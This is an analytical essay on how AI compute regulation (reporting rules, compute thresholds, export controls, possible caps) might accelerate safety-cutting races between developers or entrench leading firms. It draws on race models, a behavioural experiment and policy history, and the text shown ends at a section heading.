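# How Compute Regulation for AI Can Backfire: Faster Races and Entrenched Incumbents

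## What compute rules are, and when one backfires

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run an AI system. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps. Compute governance means public rules that act on AI through chips, data centres or the amount of compute a developer uses. Governments mostly adopt such rules to reduce some danger, such as someone using a powerful model to build a weapon, or a rival state obtaining such a model. Critics argue that some of these rules could increase the risk they target, or protect the companies already in the lead. A rule may have one of these effects without the other.

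### Why regulators act on compute

An AI model has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so once somebody publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost and no regulator can recall it. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects, and most of the case for governing AI through compute follows from that. The fullest statement of the case is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a report by nineteen researchers from universities, research institutes and OpenAI. The report bases its case on four properties of compute.

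Compute is detectable because a cluster for training a leading model holds tens of thousands of specialised chips, occupies buildings the size of several football fields, and draws up to dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. It is excludable because people must own or rent the chips to use them, and whoever holds the hardware can cut a user off. It is also quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, so legislators can write a numerical threshold into law. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated, so a government with influence over a handful of firms has influence over nearly everyone who wants to train a large model. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and at the time of the report Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing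 data-centre processors.

This matters because compute is a major ingredient in AI. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the same report, that the compute behind notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years.

The four properties are matters of degree, though. An operator can put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and even when the building is found, somebody has to monitor the machines and report what they run. Better methods also let developers reach a given capability with less compute every year. Sastry and colleagues concede this but argue that the most capable models at any given time will still need the most compute, as long as scaling up keeps improving performance.

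### Five instruments

Reporting duties require developers to tell a regulator about their models, training runs or accidents. New York's RAISE Act, for example, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and the largest will also have to send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

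A compute threshold limits a law's duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's threshold is 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10^25. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that renting enough compute for a 10^26 run would cost at least $100 million, so a university laboratory is unlikely to cross New York's threshold by accident.

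Know-your-customer rules require companies that rent out compute to check who is renting it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, introduced a version for foreign data centres in November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the company exporting the chips must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether they have Chinese owners. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, the exporter must resolve the matter before shipping.

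Chip export controls restrict who may obtain the hardware. The same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence for advanced chips going to any overseas data centre that supplies significant compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach that threshold.

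Caps limit how much compute anyone may use, and pauses stop training for a time. In the United States, these are still only proposals. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of frontier AI rules, lists mechanisms to suspend or shut down dangerous systems among the ideas in several bipartisan bills, none of them yet law. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if the model threatened in the near future to do over $1 billion of damage or to leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This power would apply to individual models and would not cap compute. Sastry and colleagues discuss a cap that would work by limiting how many chips can connect to each other at high speed, but chips with such a limit did not exist when they wrote.

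### Four outcomes

People who say that a compute rule "won't work" may mean any of several things, and the evidence they need differs in each case.

They may mean that the rule costs money. Sastry and colleagues worry, for example, that a threshold for identity checks that looks high today will cover a sizeable part of the industry once everybody uses more compute, slowing down a lot of ordinary business. That is a reason to limit the rule or drop it, but an expensive rule can still reduce the risk.

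Or they may mean that the rule does nothing. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips, is a clear example. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced it and has formally rescinded it. A rule that regulators do enforce can also miss its target. AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, less than a thousandth of New York's threshold of 10^26. If a model of that size helped somebody design a pathogen, a rule with that threshold would not cover it.

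A third complaint is that people work around the rule and so remove part of its benefit, as has happened with chip export controls. The United States barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a law firm's account, reports that they could apparently still rent time on the same chips abroad (the government now maintains that this was illegal all along). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) names one supplier, Megaspeed of Singapore, which serves Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the purpose of the November rule is to close this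 route. Import rankings don't measure how much of the benefit was lost. Some of it surely survived, because Washington can still restrict the use of rented chips in Malaysia, as it has just done, whereas chips in Shenzhen are mostly beyond its reach.

A rule backfires only if the total risk it targets ends up higher than it would have been without the rule. Suppose that without the rule, the expected harm over some fixed period is 10 arbitrary units. Developers the rule would cover account for 8, and everyone the regulator cannot reach, such as foreign firms and developers below the threshold, accounts for 2. If the rule halves the risk from covered developers to 4 and nobody else reacts, the total falls to 6. But others may well react, for example by hiring researchers the covered firms let go, or by cutting corners because they now think they can catch the leaders.

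| | Covered developers | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Rule, nobody else reacts | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Rule, benefit partly offset | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Rule, benefit fully offset | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Rule backfires | 4 | 7 | 11 |

If the risk from others rises to 5, the total is 9. That cancels three of the four points of risk reduction, but the rule still helps. If the risk from others rises to 7, the total is 11 and the rule has backfired, even though every covered developer complied and became safer. This kind of backfire occurs when a rule adds more risk outside its scope than it removes inside it.

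How likely a rule is to backfire this way depends heavily on coverage. In the example, the uncovered developers have to become more than three times as dangerous before the rule does net harm. If the risk had been split evenly, 5 and 5, halving the covered part would remove only 2.5 points, and a 50% rise in the uncovered part would cancel that. So a rule that covers nearly all the risky developers is much less likely to backfire this way than one that covers half of them.

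The figure in the covered column may not fall. A rule could increase the 8 by making covered developers race each other harder, even with no outsider involved. A pause might also lower the risk while it lasts and raise it afterwards, so whether it backfired would depend on the period measured.

### The world without the rule

The table compares two worlds at the same date, one with the rule and one without. This differs a lot from comparing risk before and after the rule, because the field moves so fast. Suppose risk stands at 10 when a rule comes in and at 13 three years later, but growing capabilities would have taken it to 16 without the rule. The rule then removed 3 points, even though risk rose. A before-and-after comparison can also hide harm. If risk falls from 10 to 9, the regulator may claim success, but if safeguards that developers were already adopting would have brought it down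 to 7, the rule added 2 points.

No one can observe the 16 or the 7. Researchers normally estimate such numbers from a comparison group, but there is hardly one here, because frontier developers (the companies training models at or near the highest capability of the day) are few and the important rules tend to affect most of them at once. Developers also start adjusting before a law takes effect. The rules keep changing too. Morrison Foerster describes US chip controls since October 2022 as expanding "in fits and starts", which leaves few periods with a stable rule to evaluate.

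The worst of these problems is probably that catastrophes are rare. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents leading laboratories have recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A count of catastrophes would therefore be zero with or without a given rule. Researchers have to use proxies, such as how much developers spend on safety, how large the leader's lead is, or where the chips end up, and any of these can change without a change in the risk.

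Road deaths are far easier to count, yet economists have argued for decades about whether car safety rules did any good. The classic paper is Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Engineering studies at the time implied that annual road deaths would be about 20 per cent higher without seat belts and the other devices that US law had begun to require. Peltzman projected the death rate forward from the years before regulation and found that actual deaths were no lower than the projection. He argued that drivers who are less likely to die in a crash have less reason to drive carefully, an effect economists call offsetting behaviour. Some of his data also suggested that people inside cars had become safer while more pedestrians died. In the table's terms, this is a full offset and not a backfire, because the total did not change and the risk moved from one column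 to the other.

Later work has mostly found a smaller effect. Robert Crandall and John Graham (1984) studied the same regulations and saw signs that drivers responded, but concluded that the engineering benefits far outweighed the response. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared US states that adopted seat-belt laws at different times. They found that belt use reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had assumed, and found no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly.

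That reassuring record may not apply directly to AI. Peltzman's drivers, who weren't competing with each other, offset their own protection. In most arguments about compute, the offset comes from a rival who stands to gain when a regulated developer slows down.

### Entrenchment

A rule entrenches incumbents if it makes the leading firms harder to displace than they would have been without it. Training frontier models costs so much that the industry would be concentrated even without regulation, so a small number of surviving firms doesn't by itself prove that a rule entrenched them.

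A compute rule can entrench incumbents without backfiring. If a licence is so expensive that only three companies can afford it, and those three take more care because they have fewer rivals behind them, the incumbents are protected from competition but total risk falls. A rule can also backfire by weakening incumbents. If it binds only the leaders, a less careful foreign company may overtake them, which raises risk. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophe might accept the licence, while someone who cares mainly about who holds power over the technology might not, even if they agree on all the facts.

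*Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) reports that France's AI Commission objected to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, saying it would reinforce American dominance by slowing AI development abroad. This objection concerns entrenchment among countries, and it does not settle whether the order made AI more or less dangerous. New York's law partly addresses the same worry about firms by reserving its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

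### An early list of side effects

The literature on how compute rules go wrong starts with people who favour them. Part of the 2024 report by Sastry and colleagues covers the rules' unintended consequences and guardrails meant to limit them. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI, which would fall under many such rules, and Heim and colleagues call suspicion of bias for that reason "healthy".

Two items on the list, the economic burden and the loss of privacy, are costs in the sense used above. Privacy suffers because monitoring large computations can expose what a person or company is doing with them. Bernabei and colleagues also ask who would do the verifying and why anyone should trust them. Under another item, the concentration of power, they mention that hackers could exploit a remote off-switch built into chips and that powerful companies may attempt regulatory capture. Such capture,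 in which companies shape the regulation to serve themselves instead of the public, is a route to entrenchment.

They also note, under the limits of effectiveness, that denying China chips strengthens its incentive to build a supply chain free of American involvement. This seems to me an example of backfiring, because such a rule not only fails but also uses up the leverage that later rules would depend on.

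The remaining unintended consequence is leaks, the only one that Sastry and colleagues describe as making a race worse. Developers keep the details of their training runs secret, sometimes even from most of their own staff. If a regulator collects those details, they can leak from one more place, and a competitor who obtains them learns how much it would have to invest to catch up. Sastry and colleagues don't estimate how likely this is.

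## Reporting rules and what rivals learn from them

Spelled out in full, the worry that reporting rules could speed up a race has four premises:

1. What a developer reports to the government reaches its rivals, because officials publish it or because it leaks.
2. The compute figures in the report tell those rivals how capable the developer's models are, or soon will be.
3. A developer that learns a rival is close cuts its safety work to stay in front or to catch up.
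4. Without the rule, it would not have known.

A reporting rule backfires in this way only if all four conditions hold and the added danger outweighs the harm the regulator prevents by using the information. Most of the research is about whether close competitors cut back on safety, and much of it builds on one short game-theory paper.

### A race between teams that can see each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team can therefore gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, which often decides the race when µ is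 small but rarely does when µ is large.

The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is called "enmity". If it doesn't, there is a disaster and everybody gets 0. At enmity 0 the losers don't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as the disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap, Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If it chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by dropping its safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, whereas letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is above Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

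At enmity 1, a leader with a gap of 0.7 chooses a safety level of 0.7, which leaves a 30% chance of disaster. If the gap is only 0.1, it chooses 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. The leader wins in both cases, and it creates the danger itself by cutting its own safety so that the laggard won't bother to try. Lower enmity reduces the risk. At enmity 0.5, a gap of 0.1 gives an 80% chance of disaster, and any gap of 0.5 or more makes the leader completely safe.

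Armstrong and colleagues then average over all the capabilities the teams might have, and compare situations where each team knows no capabilities (not even its own), only its own, or every team's. They conclude that danger increases as teams learn more, which makes their model look like an argument against reporting rules.

But a company doesn't need a government report to find out how good its own models are. What a reporting rule could change is whether it knows about its rival's, so the comparison that matters is between the last two situations. For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

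| µ | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8.3% | 22.9% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |

Learning about the rival does not change the risk in the top row. It raises the risk by about 8 points when µ is 2 and by nearly 15 when µ is 4. In the bottom row, where enmity is lower, it reduces the risk by 14 points. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks whenever it is weak, because it expects its rival to be stronger, while a team that also knows its rival's capability takes big risks only when the two are close in capability. Which of these situations is more common depends on the parameter values.

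Armstrong and colleagues note this exception themselves, and suggest that teams share more when enmity and µ are low and keep their secrets when either is high. So the model supports the case against disclosure under some conditions and contradicts it under others, and nobody has measured enmity between AI companies. (The number of teams matters too, usually for the worse.)

### How much a small lead is worth

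The assumption that the highest score always wins does a lot of work here. A team with a lead of 0.001 wins as surely as one with a lead of 1, so two nearly equal teams have every reason to fight over the last scrap of performance. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. Their racers are two states building a dangerous military technology. Each state's performance, k, is again its capability minus its safety, but performance now buys only a probability of winning:

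P(state 1 wins) = exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

The parameter m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0, the winner is random, whatever the states do. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 52.5% of the time at m = 1 and 99.3% of the time at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model converges to the earlier one.

More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because cutting safety improves a state's odds of winning by more. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart relax, while those that are level cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect usually outweighs the second, so public information is less risky than private information unless decisiveness is high. When decisiveness is low, a little extra performance hardly changes who wins, so two states that can see they are level have no good reason to give up safety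 for it.

In their main numerical example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, openness becomes the riskier condition once m rises above 6. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, which isn't extreme. But the extra risk from openness can't stay large as m keeps rising in this example, because the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which describe the limit of perfect decisiveness, give a risk of 49.5% for the same µ and enmity whether or not the teams can see each other.

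Nobody knows how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low when nobody knows which route will work, and high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Training a bigger version of last year's model looks like iteration. But a company that comes second this year can still sell its product and try again next year, which makes a small lead worth less. Disclosure is much more worrying if the race ends in a single, final breakthrough than if it is a long run of competing products.

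They also offer historical cases, the best of which is evidence against secrecy. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40. An honest public count might have slowed the buildup. They use the launch of the Sputnik satellite, also in 1957, to show that disclosure can speed up a race instead. Once the United States could see how close a rival the Soviet programme was, it stopped treating speed as a low priority and had its own satellite in orbit within four months.

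These cases fit the model less well than they first appear to. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles, so it did most of its building after it knew it was ahead. Both cases are also mainly about how fast a country built things, which is only loosely related to how carefully it built them.

### Checking that a rival has slowed down

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but thought a pause would be hard to enforce. If enforcement is the obstacle, information about rivals could make the race safer, because each company could check whether the others had paused.

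In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without a government forcing them. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety research improves at a fixed speed, g, that is slower than racing. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only if a firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. "Pacing" means that both firms stay at that limit and advance together as it rises. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability improves and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does.

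They then assume that a new capability stays hidden inside a firm for a time L, until the firm deploys it and its rival finds out. A firm can therefore cheat by pretending to pace while racing in private. By the time its rival notices, it has a lead of L × (1 − g), which it keeps even if the rival then races too.

Whether this temptation stops firms from pacing depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β) on the paper's measure, firms never pace. If it is at least (1 − g)α, pacing can survive any delay in discovering hidden capabilities, because even a secret head start isn't worth the risk of disaster. Between those two levels, pacing survives only if hidden capabilities are discovered soon enough.

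One of the paper's illustrations uses α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. With these values, and assuming for simplicity that the danger beyond the safety line is constant, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. Pacing survives a delay of up to 0.09 time units at a danger of 0.6, up to 0.27 at 0.75, and up to 0.61 at 0.9. The time units are arbitrary, but the tolerable delay grows about sevenfold across that range. Prompt disclosure therefore matters most to firms that are only just frightened enough to cooperate.

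Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an outside evaluator who works inside the company. Disclosure makes restraint possible in this version of their model, but both firms racing also remains an equilibrium at every delay, because each firm races if it expects the other to.

In *Racing to Ruin*, their other 2026 paper, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm can stop only once, and permanently. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If news of a stop travels too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. These results favour disclosure, but they change when each firm suspects that its rival may be the type that never stops. At middling levels of trust, somewhat better monitoring can then make things worse. Each firm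 would prefer to see the other stop before stopping itself, and faster news makes waiting more attractive. This can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop at once, and that equilibrium returns only when news becomes faster still.

A reporting rule can backfire in this second way only if it is good enough to make firms wait for each other's reports but too slow to make it safe for a firm to stop first. This can happen without a leak or a close race.

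Information may also help firms agree to lower the stakes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues by letting firms pledge part of any enormous profit to good causes. The pledge makes losing matter less, which has the same effect as reducing enmity. If firms pledge half the prize and value the donation as much as keeping the money, enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, and a leader with a gap of 0.1 raises its safety level from 0.1 to 0.2. Bova and colleagues find that the range of pledges worth joining is often wider when firms know each other's capabilities.

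The kind of information rivals learn matters. In the older race models, teams learn how strong their rival is, while in Fudenberg and Koh's work the useful information is whether the rival has kept its side of a bargain. A regulator could in principle disclose whether developers are keeping an agreement without revealing how strong each one is, for instance by confirming that nobody has trained a model above an agreed size but not saying who came closest.

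### Do people cut corners when a rival is close?

There is little direct evidence of how developers react to news about their rivals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asserts that when a competitor announces a breakthrough, others often cut planned safety evaluations short, but it gives no example. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days, and that people familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure. In the same month, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, saying that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This clause makes one company's safety depend on news about another, but the news is a public release, which companies would learn about without reporting rules.

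In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5. Unsafe also gave a higher payoff in each round, whatever the other player did. A game lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further by the end won a prize of 100 points.

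However, a setback could wipe out everything the winner had earned. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Of the people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis uses 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Both preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate test of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

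The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players tended to copy each other. Depending on the statistical model, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. In the type of regression they had registered beforehand, the effect was smaller, at about 1.3 times, and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

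There is weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title that falling behind drives unsafe choices. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this was barely significant (p = 0.048) and stopped being significant when the researchers left the player's first move out of the model. After a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was the opposite, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han say that these analyses were exploratory and don't establish cause and effect.

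The design is more limited as evidence about reporting rules, because all the players could see their rival's last move and progress throughout the game. The experiment therefore can't show whether seeing the rival made them more reckless or more careful. A version in which half the pairs can't see each other's moves or progress would test this directly and be cheap to run.

The copying, if it is real, also complicates the argument against disclosure, because players copied Safe moves as well as Unsafe ones. A report showing a rival taking its time over safety tests might therefore slow a race. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend transparency and monitoring as ways to relieve the pressure to match unsafe behaviour.

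### Executive Order 14110

The closest thing to a real test is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to tell the federal government about any model they trained, or meant to train, with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. They had to report how they protected the training run and the model's weights (its learned parameters) from theft, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get a model to do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power.

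In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies meet this duty through quarterly reports. The reports would have covered both what companies had done and what they planned to do in the next six months. The department expected no more than 15 companies to meet the thresholds.

The order based its reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which bars officials from disclosing information that a company submits in confidence unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. Without such a decision, rivals could see the reports only through a leak.

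The reports could well have leaked. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft traced to China broke into the email of the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, whose department would have kept the reports. A foreign government that stole one could pass it to its own companies. But developers have trouble keeping secrets too. According to the *New York Times*, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system the same year. Someone who wants to know a laboratory's plans can attack the laboratory itself and find far more there than in a quarterly form.

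President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule, so no company had to file a quarterly report under it. The department did run a pilot survey, but there is no publicly known leak of the answers or case of a developer changing its safety work because of what a rival told the government.

This is weak evidence that the danger is small. The scheme ran for just over a year, and by outside estimates no model released in that time clearly exceeded 10^26 operations, so there was little to leak. A company that had seen a stolen report would also have good reason not to reveal it.

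Other rules make some information public. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, and it presumes that any model above the Act's compute threshold poses such risk. A rival who reads the list learns that a model is probably above the threshold but not by how much, which is far short of knowing the gap in the race models.

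### What rivals know already

Outsiders can work out a good deal about a developer's compute from public information. Sastry and colleagues list using such information to estimate developers' capabilities as an option for governments. Competitors can do the same, and they probably have better engineers than governments do. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the training compute secret, partly for competitive reasons, but the research institute Epoch AI soon published an estimate of about 2 × 10^25 operations. Epoch also uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the size of large data centres.

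An analyst can estimate how much power a data center uses from satellite photos of the cooling equipment on its roof. But an accurate report would also show what the photos can't, including whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and which customer has rented them.

Even an accurate compute figure is a limited guide to capability. Sastry and colleagues point out that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with about as much data and compute as others already had. A competitor who saw only the compute would have missed the new design. Conversely, a huge training run that produced a disappointing model might frighten a rival into racing against a threat that wasn't there, much as the missile estimates of the 1950s did. The red-team results that Executive Order 14110 called for were probably more sensitive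 than the FLOP count because they describe what a model can do.

Once a model is on sale, rivals can test it, so a report on the compute behind it adds little. The argument that disclosure speeds up the race therefore mostly fails for released models. Competitors can't test unreleased models or future training runs, and they would learn from a leaked plan for the next six months much of what models of AI races assume they know. This is also the information that two companies trying to match each other's pace would most need to check. A regulator who collects it has good reason to keep the raw plans under much tighter security than the figures for released models, and to decide in advance what, if anything, rivals may learn from the plans.

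## Rules that slow some developers but not their rivals

Government rules bind only developers within the government's reach, and voluntary standards bind only those who accept them. Suppose a careful developer is nine months ahead of a careless one. The careful developer can spend eight months testing its next model and still come first. If a new rule delays it by six months of paperwork but doesn't delay its rival, the lead falls to three months. The careful developer must then test for less time or let its rival come first, and either could be more dangerous than having no rule.

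The argument holds only if a rival is both close behind and less careful, and if the six months are wasted. If the rule makes the developer spend them on tests it would otherwise have skipped, some of the lost lead has gone toward safety.

A one-sided rule can help rivals in three ways. It can slow the developers it covers directly, for example by making them wait for approval. It can push the work to a country with looser rules. Or it can make compute more expensive for the developers it covers, who can then afford less of everything, including safety research.

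### Does a narrower lead make a race more dangerous?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leading developer can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows, so a narrower lead never makes a race safer.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) get a less clear-cut result in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, two states compete for a technology, and each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, each state either waits to learn more or tries to use the technology. A state that tries can use the most capable version it knows how to build, or a weaker one it understands better. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, where e is enmity, and both lose 1 if there is a disaster.

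In one numerical example, a developer that uses its most capable version faces an 11% chance of disaster per attempt, while using a version one level down carries a 1% chance. A laggard at level 1 can only use the level 1 version at 11% risk. If it catches up to level 2, it can use that same version at 1% risk.

Whether the laggard gambles before it catches up depends on how much it dreads losing and how well its cruder technology works. Suppose an attempt with level-1 technology ends the race, in victory or disaster, 14% of the time. Solving the model with these values gives the following chances that the race ends in disaster:

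| Enmity | Laggard one level behind | Laggard has caught up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 0.95 | 41% | 7% |

At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard holds back, and catching up makes the race very slightly riskier. With other values the increase can be larger. At 0.95 the laggard gambles, and the race is about six times as dangerous as one between equals. Stafford and colleagues find more generally that a gap is riskier than a tie when enmity is high and the laggard is capable, but less risky when enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak.

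The model does not imply that governments can make a bitter race safer by slowing the leader, because the laggard in it becomes safer by learning. A rule that holds the leader back closes the gap but leaves the laggard's technology as crude as before. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading the result as general advice to narrow or widen gaps, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

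Their other finding is that safety research can make disaster more likely, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use a lead for that research. In a second example, with enmity at 0.3, researchers make the most capable version safer, cutting its chance of disaster from 21% to 16% per attempt. At 21%, both states wait while one is ahead, and they use only the weaker version if they draw level. At 16%, both use the most capable version they have at every opportunity. With the paper's other values, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%.

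This is Peltzman's offsetting behaviour again, but between competing states. It happens when a safety improvement is large enough to tempt them to use riskier technology but too small to protect them from the added risk. States that are very hostile to each other often already use their riskiest technology, so making it safer is more likely to help.

### What happens when compute costs more

A company that has to pay more for compute will buy less of it, leaving less for making its models more capable and for making them safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies which loss matters more.

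Each firm in their model buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. Performance, p, grows with the compute spent on it, raised to a power β. Safety, s, is the odds that the firm does not cause a disaster:

s = A × (safety compute)^α × p^(−θ)

The parameter A measures how productive safety research is, and θ measures how much harder models are to make safe as they become more capable. If θ is 2, a 1% rise in performance lowers the odds of safety by about 2%.

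When a firm quadruples both kinds of spending, with α and β both at 0.5, the effect on safety depends on θ. If θ is 0.5, the firm's odds of safety rise by 41%, because the extra safety work outweighs the extra capability. If θ is 2, its odds halve. Cheap compute is therefore good for safety in the first case and bad in the second. For identical firms, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price promotes safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β, that is, if the danger from extra performance grows faster than the protection from extra safety work. They checked this numerically in many cases but did not prove it.

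Take two identical firms that each have an 80% chance of causing no disaster, so the chance that at least one of them causes one is 36%. Assume that a disaster costs a firm only its chance at the prize. If the price of compute then doubles, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original price | 36% | 36% |
| Price doubles for one firm | 38% | 35% |
| Price doubles for both | 39% | 34% |

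When θ is 0.5 and both firms pay double for compute, they cut their safety compute by 48% and their performance compute by 54%. Risk rises because the weaker models are only a little easier to make safe, which doesn't offset the cut in safety compute. When θ is 2, the firms cut safety compute by 52% and performance compute by only 36%, but risk falls because even slightly weaker models are much easier to make safe.

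The middle row shows the one-sided rule, which changes risk in the same direction as a rule that covers both firms, but by roughly half as much. In this example, exempting the rival reduces the benefit of a good rule but does not make it backfire.

But firms differ, and a rule aimed at the frontier mostly constrains the strongest. Jensen and colleagues study unequal firms by giving one of them cheaper compute. When capability makes safety fairly hard to achieve, helping the more productive firm is better than helping its weaker rival, because a firm with a comfortable lead can devote more to safety. A rule that makes compute more expensive only for the leader does roughly the opposite, so it could backfire.

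They also test whether helping the more careful firm makes a race safer. If one firm thinks safety is far harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the worried firm is safer than helping its rival. If the two firms differ only modestly, helping the more worried one often makes things worse, because its rival cuts corners on safety to keep up. Burdening the more careful firm is therefore not always harmful.

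Nobody has measured θ. Jensen and colleagues cite 2022 research in which language models trained to be helpful and harmless improved at similar rates in helpfulness and harmlessness as they got larger, which suggests that cheaper compute might have been good for safety. But that research was about chatbots, and θ may well be higher for AI agents that can break into other companies' computers, since such an agent's skill is much of what makes it dangerous.

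### When a rule only delays the benefits

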